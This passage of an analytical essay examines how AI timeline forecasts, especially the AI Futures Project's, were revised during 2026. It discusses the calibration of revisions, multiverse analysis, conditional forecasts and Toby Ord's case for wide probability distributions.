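Opus 4.6 had a larger effect through the forecasters' judgement. It was one of the new models that led them to shorten the doubling time, and Kokotajlo lowered his threshold because the model impressed him. Lowering the threshold for this reason can be legitimate, since a model that is more useful than its time horizon suggests is evidence that an automated coder needs a shorter horizon than he had assumed. But the forecast becomes volatile when one model changes the data, the growth rate and the threshold together, because a disappointing successor could reverse all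 three changes.

**August 2026.** Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their method substantially, but their dates moved by only about half a year. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they explain that they had been unsure what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two other ways to estimate the date, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

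The simplest version of the forecast extrapolates the uplift minus one, because an uplift of 1 means AI gives no help. Kokotajlo assumed a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 once an automated coder arrives. The uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder's arrival in May 2028.

This method has a clearer threshold, but the starting level is harder to measure. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR believes is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at 4 on average. With the other inputs unchanged, starting from 1.2 gives May 2029 and starting from 4 gives September 2027.

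All three methods produced similar dates, which made the forecasters somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for each method, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if separate teams had chosen them. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views.

The latest revision, in November 2026, was mainly a response to new evidence. METR had found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

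Keeping only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7 figure changed the median date for a superhuman researcher to February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 times in May made the date later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of the futures that reach 1.7. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. These included one based on the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated and one based on staff members' reports of their own productivity.

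The evidence behind this revision is uncertain and hard to check. The low end of METR's range is an overall speed-up of 1.3 times. If AI caused 80% of that gain, its own contribution would be about 1.24 times, which is within the 1.15 to 1.3 that forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to thezvi. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but outsiders still can't see the redacted evidence. When several forecasters move their dates in the same week because of one report, outsiders should treat the moves as one piece of evidence.

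In the same month, Naam's comparison with real work at OpenAI and Google suggested the opposite. The disagreement is therefore partly about which evidence should change a forecast at all.

### When is a large revision a mistake?

If a forecaster expects next month's evidence to make an event look more likely, they should raise its probability now. Today's probability should already be the average of the probabilities that the forecaster might hold after seeing the evidence. The revisions of a well-calibrated forecaster can therefore be large, but nobody should be able to predict their direction. (A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time.)

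This rule applies to the probability of an event by a fixed date, not to median dates. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't arrived already, and puts the median five years away. After a year without AGI, the median is still five years away, so its date has moved a year later. This may explain some of the drift on Metaculus, but it can't explain why the AI Futures Project's dates moved earlier.

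The rule also limits how often large revisions should happen. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, raised its estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, and called such guesses "pretty reflectively unstable". A calibrated forecaster who starts at 15% has at most an even chance of ever reaching 30%, because otherwise the later probabilities would average more than 15%. A doubling is therefore unremarkable, but a rise from 10% to 50% should happen at most one time in five.

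Lifland's November revision may have been almost that large. In August he gave an automated coder a 10% chance of arriving before June 2027. By November he expected a superhuman researcher, a harder milestone, in 2027, so his probability of an automated coder by the middle of that year must have risen steeply. One such jump doesn't prove that his earlier forecast was overconfident, but a calibrated forecaster shouldn't make many of them.

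There is also a way to measure whether a long series of revisions contains too much movement. If *p* is the starting probability, then by the time the answer is known

expected sum of squared revisions = *p* × (1 − *p*)

The squared revisions to a forecast that starts at 50% should add up to 0.25 on average, which allows about six revisions of 20 percentage points. A forecaster who moves by 20 points every quarter for three years has a sum of 0.48, almost twice the expected amount, and is probably reacting to noise.

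By this test, Kokotajlo has not clearly moved too much in 2026. Early in the year he gave AGI about a 28% chance of arriving before the US presidential term ends in January 2029, so the expected sum of his squared changes is 0.20. In November the group's forecasters put the chance of AGI before 2028 between 35% and 65%. If he rose from 28% to 65% in one step, the squared change would be 0.14. Several smaller steps in the same direction would add up to less.

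Forecasts can also move too slowly, which produces a run of revisions in the same direction. Lifland's dates moved later twice in 2025 and then earlier three times in 2026. But five revisions are too few to show a pattern, because a fair coin tossed five times switches between heads and tails at most once 31% of the time.

thezvi does accuse forecasters of moving too slowly. He argues that OpenAI and Anthropic had already described their internal pace, and that people should have made many of the November revisions months earlier. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times about six weeks before METR's report. On the other side, he reports that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. Forecasters also had reason to discount what AI companies said about themselves until someone independent had checked it.

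Short-range forecasts can show whether a revision is overdue. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel to predict the longest 80% time horizon of any model at the end of 2026. The median forecast was about 3.4 hours. On May 8, the best measured value was already 3.1 hours.

At a doubling time of four months, the remaining gap would close in about two weeks, and the trend would reach about 12 hours by the end of the year. Even if the May measurement was twice the true value, the same growth would lead to about 6 hours. The panel's forecast was almost certainly too low, so experts who based longer-range dates on it should have moved them earlier.

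### What could make the dates steadier?

One remedy is to publish the results of every reasonable combination of analysis choices, which statisticians call a multiverse analysis. A specification curve shows the same results sorted from lowest to highest. The table for April's revision is a small example, with 12 dates that run from May 2028 to September 2031 and a midpoint in the summer of 2029. If Kokotajlo had published such a table in December, readers would have seen in April that he had moved from one plausible combination to another.

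Someone still has to decide which combinations are reasonable, and the combinations are not equally likely. Adding several similar estimates of fast growth would move the midpoint earlier without any new information. A multiverse analysis also covers only the alternatives that someone has thought of, and the table omits the choice that caused the largest revision, how to model AI's effect on research.

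Replacing a model changes a forecast less when the forecast averages several models. In August, each forecaster weighted the three methods and combined the results. If a new method starts with a third of the weight, its early mistakes affect the forecast less than if it replaced all the others. But averaging can't remove errors that the models share, and all three methods relied on the same assumptions about how fast compute would grow.

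A conditional forecast gives a separate date for each scenario instead of combining the scenarios into a single date. For example, a forecaster can give one date for compute that keeps growing at its present rate and another for compute that slows in 2028. If the slowdown comes, readers can switch to the second date without waiting for a new forecast. The AI Futures Project clarified in August that its own dates assume AI advances as fast as technically possible. If governments decided to slow development, those dates would no longer apply, but this would not show that the forecasters were wrong about the technology.

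Forecasts can also be conditional on future evidence. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute collected such forecasts in a pilot with eight experts and ten superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions. One question was how likely AI progress was to become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027. Readers can compare answers like these with how forecasters revise their forecasts when the evidence arrives. If someone had said in August how much a 1.7-fold speed-up would change their date, others could have judged in November whether the revision was proportionate.

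Testing forecasting methods on later data, as Epoch AI did with its candidate trends, shows which methods deserve weight. AI trends are so short that these tests mostly cover forecasts of a year or less, and a model that predicts well over six months can still have the wrong shape for a five-year forecast.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the published scenario *AI 2027* with actual events and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the scenario's rise from full coding automation to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, instead of during 2027. By July 2026, newer data had raised the estimate to about 75%.

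Even the grading depended on how the forecasters combined the results. Progress was at 58% to 66% of the predicted pace when they averaged by category, but across individual predictions the mean was 75% and the median 84%. They preferred the first method, but the gap between the two was as large as the change that six months of new data produced.

### Are wide ranges useful?

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that people should use a wide probability distribution instead of choosing between short and long timelines. Well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of years. Many of the forecasters known for naming a single year also have wide distributions.

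Ord's main example is Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast for AGI. The most likely year was 2028, but the chance of AGI by then was only 27%. The median was 2030, four years away, and the 80% range ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord thinks almost everyone who hears "four years" takes it to mean about three to five. His own median for transformative AI, which he defines roughly as AI that could take over the world or double the pace of technological progress, is 2038, and his 80% range runs from three to a hundred years away.

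A forecaster's median can move by years even when the range is wide. In December 2025, Lifland's 80% range for the arrival of an automated coder ran from mid-2027 to 2085, and his median moved two and a half years by the following August. That move is small compared with the range, and both medians lie well inside it.

A forecast's range can also widen as evidence comes in. A member of the AI Futures Project told a reader that another year of data should reduce uncertainty on average but could easily increase it. If progress disappoints, more of the probability moves into later years, when growth is slower, and spreads out over them. Lifland's range narrowed as his median moved earlier, and by August its upper end was 2070.

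Ord thinks a minister who hears that AGI could arrive next year or in 25 years misuses that uncertainty by choosing whichever date suits existing policy, or by waiting until experts agree. He accepts that many ministers would do this, so a range of decades can seem to give people little guidance. But if a volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, the mayor of a nearby town can't ignore the risk just because experts also consider no eruption plausible. Waiting for agreement doesn't work either, since the uncertainty will probably last until it is too late to prepare.

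Ord recommends preparing for several possible arrival dates for transformative AI, and giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability would justify because the world is least prepared for it. He also defends slow projects such as books, which take about five years to plan, write, publish and influence people. He gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so a book keeps roughly 80% of its expected value.

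Some people accept the wide distribution but still think most work should assume short timelines. They argue that early arrival would be more dangerous, that it is easier to plan for a world that resembles today's, and that work done for an early date usually remains useful if AI arrives later. Ord agrees that governments and universities should prepare more for early arrival, but he thinks people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take five years or more.

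The best plan depends on both how wide the range is and how much probability falls in the early years. If transformative AI had a 50% chance of arriving within five years, Ord's book would lose half its expected value, and a shorter project might be better.
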